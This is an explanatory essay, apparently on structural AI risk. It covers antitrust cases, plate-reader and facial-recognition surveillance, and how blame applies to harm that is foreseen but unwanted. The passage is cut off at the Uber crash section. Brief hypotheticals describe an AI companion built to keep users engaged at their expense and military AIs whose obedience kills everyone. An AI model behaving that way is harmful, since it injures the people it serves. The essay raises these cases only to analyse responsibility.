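An American court found this kind of conduct in the case over Google's search engine. Google paid Apple, Samsung and others more than $26 billion in 2021 alone to make its search engine the default on phones and browsers. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He found that the deals covered about half of American search queries and denied rivals the users they needed to improve. In September 2025, he banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, but he refused to make it sell its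 browser, Chrome. Google appealed in January 2026 and the government in February.

The judge also accepted that Google had built the best search engine, and that search engines improve as more people use them. Those advantages would have favoured a large firm even without the contracts, so Google's position was only partly the result of deliberately excluding rivals. That exclusion was not a misuse of AI, because Google relied on money and contracts, which a company could use to protect a monopoly in any product.

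Software was more central to the case against RealPage, an American company whose programs recommend rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued in August 2024, alleging that RealPage collected private data from competing landlords and used it to help them all charge more. In November 2025, the department proposed a settlement that would stop the company from using competing landlords' recent private data to recommend rents. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing.

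If the allegation was true, people used software to arrange what the programs in the experiments had arrived at without anyone planning it. That would be misuse on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, even without malice. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal access to data as support for the theory behind the case. The support is indirect, because they restricted what one seller could see, whereas the settlement restricts what RealPage can use on behalf of all its clients.

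### Is the AI industry itself becoming a monopoly?

AI developers have high fixed costs, which under the entry model should leave few firms in the market, but so far they compete hard. Stanford University's AI Index reported in April 2025 that the gap in users' ratings between the best and the tenth-best model had shrunk from 11.9 to 5.4 per cent in a year. In September 2026, Lee could buy similar small models from four companies, at list prices from 5 cents to a dollar per million tokens (fragments of words) of input.

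One reason may be that a newcomer doesn't always have to pay the full fixed cost. A firm can download DeepSeek-R1 and sell services based on it without having trained it. Investors may also fund years of losses in the hope that their company will be among the survivors. In that case, the number of developers today is a poor guide to how many the market can hold, and some will leave when the money runs out.

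Cloud computing, which most AI companies rely on, is more concentrated. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each received between 30 and 40 per cent of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure. It attributed this partly to the structure of the market, because data centres are expensive and customers find it hard to switch. But it also concluded that Microsoft was harming competition through licensing terms that made some of its software more expensive to run on rivals' clouds. Microsoft disputed this.

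To find out whether the concentration would exist without the licensing terms, an economist would have to know how much a new cloud company must spend to enter and how much it could then earn. This is easy in the entry model because its numbers are invented. For a real market the estimates are uncertain, and the companies that know the costs best have reasons to keep them private.

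## Does the growth of AI surveillance need malice or error?

Surveillance is the other harm that *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* says need not involve malintent or incompetence. Its explanation is that AI increases the payoff from building surveillance systems. Spelled out, the argument is that AI makes it cheaper to collect, search and combine records of what people do, so more uses become worth paying for. Each buyer has a purpose it could defend in public, such as finding stolen cars. Together, the buyers end up with a record of almost everyone's movements, though none of them set out to create one.

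Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that privacy could also be eroded maliciously. A government that spies on its critics therefore doesn't refute their argument, but the argument still requires a real example of a surveillance system that grew without malice or error.

### The price of following someone

Secret tracking used to be expensive. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated that following a car unnoticed costs the FBI about $275 an hour. This takes five cars with an agent in each, at about $50 an hour per agent and $5 an hour per car. A GPS device requires only four hours of agents' time to fit and remove, plus a service fee of $40 a month.

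| Method | One day | 28 days | Cost per hour over 28 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five cars | $6,600 | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car and a radio beeper | $2,720 | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS device | $240 | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location data from the cheapest carrier | $30 | $30 | $0.04 |

Following someone with five cars for four weeks cost 770 times as much as tracking them with a GPS device. None of that saving came from AI. The estimates leave out the cost of equipment and, more importantly, of reviewing the data. With a GPS device, the police still have to choose a car and read the log of where it went, so following everybody would remain very expensive. AI can reduce the cost of that work.

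Number-plate readers illustrate the size of the reduction. They are roadside cameras with software that turns each picture of a passing car into a record that police can search. The largest American supplier, Flock Safety, told the Washington Post that its cameras log about 20 billion scans a month, according to Bored Panda's *Had An Abortion, Search For Female*. Typing in those plates by hand, at one second each, would take 5.6 million hours a month and cost $278 million at $50 an hour. The software can also note a car's make, colour and distinguishing marks, so an officer can search for a white minivan with bumper stickers without knowing its plate.

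Where people still do the work of surveillance, their labor is the expensive part. Chesterfield County, Virginia, proposed to spend $60,000 on maintaining 141 Flock cameras and more than $260,000 on three staff to interpret the data, according to a summary of local reporting in *Articles & Evidence*, a page on the campaign website Stop Flock. If the budget covers a year, maintenance costs about 5 cents an hour per camera, though this is not the full price of the system.

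### More searches become worth making

Suppose the police track a car whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If four weeks of tracking cost $184,800, they would do it only for the most serious crimes. If it cost $240, they would do it for a stolen car worth $5,000 even with only a 5 per cent chance of recovering it, because the expected benefit would be $250. Once the cameras are installed, one more search costs almost nothing, so an officer can make one out of curiosity.

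Bankston and Soltani borrow the idea of a structural right to privacy from the law professor Harry Surden. When tracking is difficult and costly, the cost protects people as a law would, and the protection disappears when the cost falls, even if no legislature votes to remove it. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned similarly in *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about police who had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. He wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical.

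Combining records matters as much as collecting them. One camera shows that a car passed, but combining its records with another camera's can show the car's journey. Ten cameras make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. A town that adds one camera to a network of 100 pays for one camera but creates 100 new pairs. Many of the drivers whose journeys these pairs reveal live elsewhere and have no vote in the town. As with the ten firms that skipped a safety check, the buyer gets the benefit and much of the harm falls on others.

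### How the number-plate network grew

Flock told Axios that it has over 120,000 cameras across the United States (*Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*, 2026). Its customers and target markets include police forces, schools, private businesses, residential communities and places of worship, according to BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates*. None of these needs a malicious reason to want a camera. Police, for example, like license plate readers because the devices help solve crimes, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026).

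Much of the growth happened without a public decision. AZCIR's *Arizona police access Flock's national database for free, and with no contract*, an investigation by a non-profit newsroom, found that Arizona agencies had run more than 110,000 searches of Flock's database without buying its cameras or holding a paid contract. Phoenix police ran over 100,000 of them. Their chief had signed a free agreement with Flock in June 2021, which never went before the city council. Phoenix says the searches helped solve murders and find missing people. In some places Flock itself offered the free access, which is an ordinary way for a company to win customers.

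This is close to the innocent growth that the argument requires, but it did involve error. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) describes governments struggling to oversee plate readers that they "rushed to install". Legislators could also have limited how long police keep the data without banning the cameras. The ACLU of Rhode Island's *Letter* (2026) to a town council points out that New Hampshire requires police to delete plate data after three minutes. Rhode Island's police generally keep it for 30 days. Three minutes is long enough to raise an alarm when a stolen car drives past, but not to find out where a suspect drove last week. So a state that wanted the readers only to catch car thieves had little reason to let police store a month of everyone's movements.

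Early buyers of Flock's cameras have a better excuse than later ones. A town that put up a few cameras in the company's first years could hardly have known how large the network would become. By 2026 the objections were well known. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What to know about Flock Safety* (2026) reports that in April the council of Dunwoody, a city near Atlanta, unanimously renewed its contract although many residents had urged it not to. The mayor shared some of their concerns and had the city's lawyers rework the contract first. The council may have wanted only to reduce crime, but it knew it was also supporting a large surveillance network. Whether that knowledge changes the category of risk depends on how one treats side effects that people foresee but do not want.

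The network has also begun to lose customers. DeFlock, a group that campaigns against the cameras, counted 23 governments that ended or rejected contracts or switched cameras off between July and mid-August 2026. That is a tiny share of the more than 6,000 communities where Flock says it operates. Denver dropped Flock in February and hired another company, Axon, to run its readers, with new rules on storing data and sharing it with federal authorities. So a city can limit the harm on its own, but its readers may stay up even after it drops the supplier.

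### Stalkers, protests and an abortion

Some people have used this ordinary system maliciously. According to a Washington Post investigation summarised by Bored Panda, the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, searched for the licence plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. For months, the woman could not work out how he always knew where she was. She bought a hidden-camera detector and had a mechanic check her car for trackers three times. Investigators arrested him in November 2025, but the case never reached trial.

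The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists 197 incidents involving automated licence-plate readers, or ALPRs, including stalking and wrongful stops. The institute is a law firm that is suing two cities over their readers, so it has a reason to look for abuses, and many of its entries are allegations. In one, prosecutors in Lufkin, Texas, charged an officer who had allegedly searched more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. Few officers with a personal motive could have arranged for five cars to follow someone, at $275 an hour. Plate searches cost so little that police can look for every stolen car, and an officer can also use them to check on an ex-girlfriend every hour.

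It is hard to tell how common such abuse is. Atlanta's police audited 115,578 searches made in 2026 and flagged about 79 (0.07 per cent) for further review, but audits depend partly on the reasons officers type in. In Norfolk, Virginia, the three most common entries ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* reviewed dozens of stalking cases and found that most came to light because victims complained, while internal investigations first uncovered only a few. Audits may now be catching more, since The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that many allegations in Georgia surfaced after Flock released an auditing tool.

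Other cases involve mistakes. In August 2026, police in Brookfield, Wisconsin, stopped an innocent person with guns drawn because of an alert for a vehicle that should not have been in the system. Others involve official purposes that the first buyers probably never considered. EFF's *Flock Safety's Feature Updates Cannot Make Automated License Plate Readers Safe* (2025) recounts how a Texas sheriff's office searched data from more than 83,000 readers for a woman it suspected of managing her own abortion. The Institute for Justice says her abusive partner asked for the search. The ACLU's letter says police in some states have used the system to monitor protests.

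In *The Trouble with Flock Cameras is the Surveillance System's Architecture*, Fradella (2026) blames the system's design, not just some of its users. Flock changed part of that design in August 2026, when it made misuse detection compulsory for all customers and cut the default storage period from 30 days to seven in some places. The shorter period gives a stalker with access to the system fewer records to search, but he can still search those from the past week.

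### Facial recognition and protest in China

There is evidence that local governments in China bought AI surveillance specifically to control political unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with government purchasing records, which included 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI. It then compared prefectures, the units of local government below the province, from one quarter to the next.

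When unrest in a Chinese prefecture was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), its security agencies' purchases of facial-recognition AI were 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest. Fast-growing cities might have both more unrest and more purchases, so the researchers also looked at unrest predicted from rain, thunder and similar weather, which affects whether people turn out, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted in this way was also followed by more purchases, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

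It was harder to tell whether the technology worked, because places with more unrest bought more of it. Comparing protests in places with and without it would be misleading. The study instead compared how much weather that favours protest increased unrest in places where agencies had already bought different amounts of AI. Where past purchases were one standard deviation higher, the effect of such weather was about a quarter smaller. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect.

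In the study, high-resolution cameras alone did not suppress unrest, but cameras combined with facial recognition reduced the effect of the weather on unrest by half or more. Police forces that bought the AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is consistent with AI replacing some of the labour that used to make surveillance expensive.

The evidence that AI reduced unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest led to purchases. Agencies did not buy the technology at random, and in the simplest version of the analysis, the result is statistically significant only by a loose standard. The researchers also acknowledge that they inferred the political motive from the timing of the contracts. Chinese governments also use AI to reduce crime and manage traffic.

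Deliberate surveillance can also make innocent surveillance easier. Within two years of winning a first contract of this type, companies had produced about 49 per cent more software, including software for commercial customers, and were about three times as likely to start exporting. A shop that buys facial recognition to catch thieves may be using a product that developed from efforts to stop protests.

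### The same purchase with a different motive

One contract in the study was with a city police department in Heilongjiang, in north-east China. It was meant to "increase the capacity of its identity information collection system", which had to cover at least 30 million people. A police force could use the same words to buy the same technology for finding missing children, and the loss of privacy might be the same.

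The difference is what the buyer would count as failure. If Dunwoody's cameras caught car thieves but recorded nothing about anyone else, the town would have everything it says it wants. An official who bought facial recognition to stop protests would have wasted the money if people kept protesting, because his aim is to control ordinary people. If suppressing protest is unethical, using AI for it is misuse by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, even if the official believes he is keeping the peace.

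The motives for using surveillance equipment can also change after it is bought. A town that bought a license plate reader to find stolen cars may later elect a mayor who wants to use it to learn who attends protests. Anyone sorting risks by cause has to decide whether to classify the purchase or the later use. *The AI risk repository* lists surveillance under malicious actors.

A dispute in February 2026 involved a similar problem. The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of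 Americans, which it called illegal. It nevertheless designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. OpenAI said its own agreement with the department also ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

Neither side claimed to want mass surveillance. They disagreed about whether the law was enough to prevent it and about who should set the limits. If Amodei is right about the law, officials could end up with something close to mass surveillance through lawful purchases, each made for a reasonable purpose.

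### Can well-meant surveillance be wrong in itself?

*Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* (Ferguson 2022) describes a debate over whether to trust the police with surveillance technology, ban it or regulate it. Those who favour a ban object to the power the technology gives the police, not just to a few bad officers. When Flock announced new safeguards, DeFlock replied that no guardrails or regulations would be enough, because the cameras violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The Institute for Justice argues that a government able to track people to their jobs, churches and doctors holds a power over private life that the Constitution does not allow. On this view, holding the power is wrong even if nobody misuses it, just as a neighbour who secretly copies your house key wrongs you even if he only wants it in case of fire and never uses it.

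Bankston and Soltani propose a legal rule that likewise ignores motive. If a new method of tracking is at least ten times cheaper than the old one, police who use it intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Following a suspect with five cars costs only about 2.6 times as much as using one car and a beeper, so beepers pass this test, but GPS tracking fails it. Mass surveillance would always fail, because the cost per person approaches zero as the number of people grows. Bankston and Soltani expect critics to object that the rule makes efficient policing unconstitutional, and they reply that they welcome efficiency but oppose a radical increase in police power without new legal limits.

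Supporters of the cameras reply that public safety is at stake as well as privacy. Flock says its products aided about a million police investigations last year and helped find about 10,000 missing people. Dunwoody's mayor says the technology has reduced crime there. Austin ended its contract in 2025, and in May 2026 its mayor said the cameras could have helped police find three suspects in a shooting spree more quickly. These claims come from the seller and from politicians, and they don't show how many of the cases police would have solved without the cameras. But if even a small share of those missing people would otherwise have died, banning the cameras would also do serious harm.

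Both positions, if fully accepted, make surveillance a weaker example of structural harm. If mass surveillance is wrong whatever the motive, everyone who knowingly takes part is using AI unethically, which is misuse on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broad definition. If the benefits outweigh the loss of privacy, there may be no overall harm to explain. Surveillance is an example of structural harm only if each buyer acts acceptably and the combined result is still bad.

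That is possible, because a few cameras in one town reveal much less than a national network does. But the network exists partly because agencies agreed to let one another search their data, so someone looking for fault should examine those agreements as well as the decisions to buy cameras.

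## Is a harm that was foreseen but not wanted misuse, accident or neither?

The council of Dunwoody knew that its cameras fed a national surveillance network, though it may have wanted only to reduce crime. Many of the worst harms people fear from AI could come about in a similar way, when somebody expects a bad side effect, doesn't want it, and goes ahead anyway. That person has no malintent, because they don't want the harm, and they need not be incompetent, because they may have judged the consequences correctly. So if a structural harm is one that needs neither malintent nor incompetence, the harm caused by a company that knowingly endangers the public to make money seems to qualify, though few people would call the company innocent.

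### Krueger's complaint about "accident"

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes such a company. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is a risk of human extinction or something comparably final.) He expects developers to release dangerous systems recklessly because other people will suffer most of the harm. He considers this the default for any technology that could seriously harm outsiders, unless governments regulate it.

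Krueger thinks "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and "misuse" that someone malicious intended it. In his view, the developers should have known better, and some of them almost certainly did. He writes that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. A developer who takes a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone accepts a 1 per cent risk of dying himself, as some mountaineers do. He also imposes that risk on eight billion others, which means 80 million expected deaths.

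Most of the objections on LessWrong, the forum where Krueger posted this, were about the word "accident" rather than the risk. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, said he associates the word with painfully obvious risks that nobody mitigated, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally drives through the front door of an IKEA, and noted that President Carter's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned lots of blame. Erich Grunewald added that in aviation "accident" means roughly an unplanned and undesired loss, and that engineers who use the word take the risk of crashes very seriously.

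These examples show that people can call something an accident without excusing anyone, but usage varies. Olivier Coutu replied that road safety specialists are abandoning the word because it sounds like a child's excuse for breaking a vase. Krueger conceded that "accident" can mean a result nobody deliberately chose, but denied that people usually mean only that.

The word "structural" can mislead in the opposite direction. Shah thinks it sounds as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that avoiding the word would lead people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful. Another reader suggested using "recklessness" instead. Rob Bensinger replied that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would conclude that the warning wasn't about them.

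Krueger later added that he objected mainly to using "misuse" and "accident" as a dichotomy, rather than to either word. Byrnes agreed, but he still finds the distinction between intended and unintended results useful for explaining AI risk to newcomers. Byrnes imagined two countries at war whose generals each tell an AI system to win. Both systems obey, and everyone dies in the crossfire. The systems do nothing their designers didn't want, and neither side need be villainous. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers intended human extinction.

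Bensinger had proposed sorting disasters by whether the developers intended them. Krueger asked whether "intend" meant that they sought the outcome, or only that it was a known or predictable result of what they did. Criminal lawyers have faced the same question, and they use more than two categories.

### One release, five degrees of fault

A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests borrowing the legal scale of culpability. The best-known American version is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962. England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts 25 US states whose culpability rules show the Code's influence. The Code defines four guilty states of mind, and a person with none of them is usually not guilty of a crime.

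Suppose a company releases a chatbot that advises people about medicines and recommends a dangerous dose once in every 100,000 conversations. The release date, the software and the number of people hurt are the same in every row below.

| Degree of fault | Test in the Code | The chatbot's developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | He aims to cause the harm | Wants users to take dangerous doses |
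| Knowledge | He is practically certain that he will cause it | Has measured the error rate |
| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Has seen one bad answer, and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it reveals a real flaw |
| Negligence | He is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it | Never tested the chatbot's advice on doses |
| None | He neither knew nor should have known | Tested carefully, but the harm comes from a drug interaction that no doctor had discovered |

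The bottom four developers differ only in what they knew or should have known. More knowledge would not make any of them like the developer at the top, because he differs in what he wants.

English judges draw the line between intention and knowledge in a different place from the American drafters. In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords held that a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if it was virtually certain to result from his actions and he knew that. Lawyers call this oblique intent. Suppose a man bombs a plane to claim the insurance on his cargo. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows they will. An English jury may find that he intended their deaths. The American drafters reserved "intentionally" for people who act with the purpose of causing the harm, so by their definition he kills the passengers knowingly but not intentionally. He is a murderer under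 either rule. The disagreement over what counts as intentional suggests that AI researchers won't settle whether a foreseen but unwanted harm is misuse, accident or neither by relying on the ordinary meaning of the word.

The chatbot also shows how scale can turn a small risk into near certainty. If people have a million conversations with it, the expected number of dangerous answers is ten, and the chance of at least one is 99.995 per cent. A developer who has measured the error rate can therefore be almost sure that the chatbot will give somebody dangerous advice, even though each user is very unlikely to receive any.

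But knowing this doesn't always make the release wrong. A government that builds a motorway can be just as certain that people will die on it, yet we don't consider its engineers killers. If the chatbot also sends 200 people to hospital in time to save their lives, releasing it may be the right decision. The Code's definition of recklessness allows for this because it covers only "unjustifiable" risks. To decide whether a developer was reckless, a jury must therefore consider both what he knew and whether the benefits were worth the danger.

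### Where the two AI categories put the chatbot

Zwetsloot and Dafoe define an accident by how the AI system behaves, not by what its makers knew. The dangerous doses are therefore an accident in all of the bottom four rows, because no developer there intended the chatbot to recommend them. Wentworth and Byrnes use the word in a similar way. This definition makes "accident" almost useless for assigning blame, because it covers both a developer who had measured the error rate and one who could not have known about the danger.

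Suppose a company sells an AI companion designed to keep people talking for as long as possible, and is practically certain that some of them will lose sleep and drop their friends. The harm is not an accident, because the companion does what its makers intended. If selling it is unethical, the harm counts as misuse in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broad sense, although it is a little odd to say that a company uses a product it sells to others. If selling it is acceptable, the harm is neither misuse nor accident. So a foreseen but unwanted harm can be misuse, an accident or neither, depending on whether the system behaved as intended and whether accepting the harm was wrong.

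If knowing about a flaw leaves a developer worse off, he has a reason not to run the test that would reveal it. The Code partly deals with this by treating someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists as knowing it, unless he actually believes otherwise. That wouldn't cover a developer who put the chance of a flaw at one in five. Legislatures can remove the incentive by punishing the harm regardless of what the company knew, and the Code leaves room for such laws. Without them, the rule discourages capable companies from looking for flaws, which would make it a structural cause of harm.

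People also find the middle of the scale hard to apply. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested whether ordinary people could sort conduct into the Code's categories. ABA Journal's *Jurors Confuse Knowing and Reckless Conduct, Study Finds* describes the study's stories about John, who drops planks onto a bike trail. In one he has planned to injure noisy cyclists, and in another a sudden wind blows the planks out of his hands. According to Justia Verdict's *Why Can't Jurors Distinguish Knowing From Reckless Misconduct* (2012), people were very good at recognising purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct but could not reliably tell knowing from reckless. A follow-up study, *The Language of Mens Rea*, described the difficulty as profound, particularly for recklessness.

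Courts can often avoid deciding whether a defendant was knowing or reckless, because proof of knowledge also suffices for a crime that requires only recklessness. Researchers who want to count AI risks by category can't avoid the question so easily. Krueger's typical developer, who accepts a danger to others for his own benefit, could be either, and the people in these experiments were least reliable at telling the two apart.

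### Does the chairman harm the environment intentionally?

Whether someone had malintent may not be a plain fact about his mind. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) found that people's judgements of intention depend partly on whether they think the result is good or bad.

Joshua Knobe, a philosopher then at Princeton, randomly assigned 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. In the other story, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman cares just as little about that.

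Most people who read about the harm (82 per cent) said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. His stated attitude was the same in both stories. Knobe then gave 42 people a military version in which a lieutenant cares only about taking a hill. When taking the hill meant sending soldiers into the line of fire, 77 per cent said he had put them there intentionally, compared with 30 per cent who said he had moved them out of the line of fire intentionally when it meant doing that.

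Across the two experiments, people gave the man in charge an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad, and 1.4 out of 6 for praise when it was good. Those who assigned more praise or blame were also more likely to call the side effect intentional. Knobe suggested that the willingness to blame may lead people to call a side effect intentional.

The result has held up well in large studies. Klein and colleagues repeated 28 psychological findings in *Many labs 2* (2018), with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, and 15 of the findings replicated, including Knobe's. The effect was 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in the original, according to FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a database of replications. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) used a random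 sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found that 90.5 per cent called the harm intentional, while 7.5 per cent called the benefit intentional. Managers showed the effect more strongly than other people, although they might have been expected to sympathise with the chairman.

This asymmetry isn't universal, though. *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures* (Robbins, Shepard and Rochat, 2017) found the usual pattern, or a tendency towards it, in most places. In a Samoan village, where the story was about a high chief instead of a chairman, people were more likely to call the good side effect intentional than the bad one, and people in Vanuatu showed a weaker tendency in the same direction. Follow-up experiments suggested that the leader's status may explain the reversal. A Persian-language study, *Measuring the Replicability of the Knobe Effect*,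 tested 16 stories on 416 Iranian students, 26 per story, and found the asymmetry in none of the stories.

Some philosophers think people call the harm intentional only because they don't want to seem to excuse the chairman. If so, people should stop calling it intentional once they can condemn him in another way. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler tested this in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* by asking 67 people to rank four statements about the harmful programme. The statement that the chairman harmed the environment knowingly and deserves blame, but didn't do it intentionally, was ranked first by 21 per cent. The statement that he harmed it both knowingly and intentionally and deserves blame was ranked first by 52 per cent. So most of them weren't using "intentionally" just to express blame.

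People may still be making a mistake when they call bad side effects intentional. *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?* (Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti, 2025) found that people who reasoned more deliberately were less inclined to do so. Perhaps trained analysts would be more consistent than people in a park. But earlier studies cited by Robbins and colleagues found the same asymmetry in what people say an agent knew, so asking analysts about knowledge instead of intention might not solve the problem.

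The chairman has no malintent in the strict sense, since he doesn't wish to harm anything. Whether a company harmed people intentionally is a different question, and an analyst's answer will probably depend partly on how much the analyst disapproves. Two analysts could agree about everything an AI company knew and wanted, and one could still call the harm misuse while the other called it structural.

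### Responsibility without blame

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young tried to describe harms that many people help cause without being at fault. In her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she tells the story of Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. The flats she can afford are far from her job, so she buys a car. She finds somewhere to live, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, and she has spent her savings on the car. She and her children may become homeless.

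The people Sandy deals with treat her decently and obey the law. Her trouble comes from the combined effect of what landlords, developers, employers and planners do, mostly for acceptable reasons. Young calls this structural injustice and distinguishes it from wrongs done by an individual or by a repressive state. Young argues that everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a responsibility to help change it, which they can do only by organising with others. How much each person should do depends on their power, how much they benefit from the injustice, their interest in ending it, and their ability to act collectively.

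Young separates this responsibility from blame. Blaming people means singling them out as guilty of a past wrong, which tends to excuse everyone else and make the accused defensive. Her kind of responsibility concerns what people should do next. She still wants courts to punish identifiable wrongdoers, such as a factory owner who breaks labour laws. A shopper who buys clothes from that factory isn't guilty of what happened there, but is responsible for helping to change the industry.

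Young's account is a good answer to Shah's worry that "structural" sounds like an excuse, because it implies that an engineer may be blameless for joining an AI company and still have a duty to press for safety rules that bind the whole industry.

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the book's foreword, thought this let people off too lightly. She argued that someone who has a responsibility to act and doesn't is guilty once the time for acting has passed. Otherwise nobody would ever be guilty, because the duty would always lie in the future. Suppose the head of an AI company knows that competition is making the industry careless, and could propose common rules this year but doesn't. On Young's account, he should propose them next year, and Nussbaum would add that he has already done wrong by not proposing them this year.

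Nussbaum seems right about this, at least for people who knew of the problem and could have done something useful, because a responsibility that nobody can be blamed for neglecting is hard to distinguish from a suggestion. Young's point about defensiveness may still be a good reason not to begin a campaign for safety rules by calling the engineers guilty, but they could be guilty even if saying so is unhelpful. If Nussbaum is right, a harm that begins as purely structural can stop being so as more of the people involved learn about it and do nothing.

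### How much room is left?

Taken literally, "no malintent and no incompetence" excludes only harm done on purpose, at the top of the legal scale, and negligence, near the bottom. It doesn't exclude the developer who measured the error rate and released the chatbot anyway. Recklessness could be called a kind of incompetence, since it is a failure of care, but a company that correctly calculates that a gamble will pay off has shown skill. This reading makes structural risk a large category that includes most of what Krueger describes, but also includes the actions of people who are not "well-intentioned" in any ordinary sense.

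The stricter reading excludes any harm for which someone is at fault, whether through purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. It leaves some harms that nobody could have foreseen. The first motorists, for example, could not have known about climate change. AI companies will find it harder to claim ignorance, because in May 2023, four months after Krueger's post, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But a developer can't tell from a general warning about extinction which product will be dangerous.

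Another possible excuse is that one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference. Derek Parfit argued against this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an example in which a thousand torturers each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. Together they cause agony, and Parfit argued that each of them acts wrongly. But his torturers gain nothing important from pressing the button, while a motorist may need to get to work. So a small contribution seems to excuse someone only when they would have to give up something important to avoid it.

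Companies may also say that competition left them no choice. American judges rejected a similar defence in the case of the *T.J. Hooper*, a tugboat whose owners had not given it a working radio. In 1928 it and another tug were towing coal barges when they sailed into a gale that radio forecasts had predicted, and two of the barges were lost. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand ruled in 1932 that the owners were still liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company that skips a test because all its rivals skip it could be negligent for the same reason.

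The defence is stronger when holding back would make things worse. Some AI developers argue that if they stopped, less careful companies would take the lead. If that is true, they may be justified in taking a risk they would rather avoid, and any resulting harm could be foreseen and unwanted without being their fault, or perhaps anyone's. But these developers stand to earn a great deal if people believe the argument. They also rely on a guess about how their rivals would behave, which outsiders can rarely check.

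The remaining cases involve ordinary self-interest. Each of the ten firms that skipped a safety check knowingly imposed a total loss of 9 on the other nine to gain 2 for itself. A monopolist who charges the most profitable price also knows that customers will be worse off, but most people don't think a shopkeeper acts wrongly by charging what customers will pay. The more of this behaviour someone accepts as fair competition, the more harms they will consider nobody's fault.

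## Can one event be misuse, accident and structural at once?

Most disasters have several causes, often of different kinds. One person may act out of malice, another may make a mistake, and a third may give in to pressure from competitors, all contributing to the same harm. A simple way to check whether a factor mattered is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it, which lawyers call the but-for test. Investigators have published enough about three events involving AI to try the test on them, though they have studied the oldest in far more detail than the other two.

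### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

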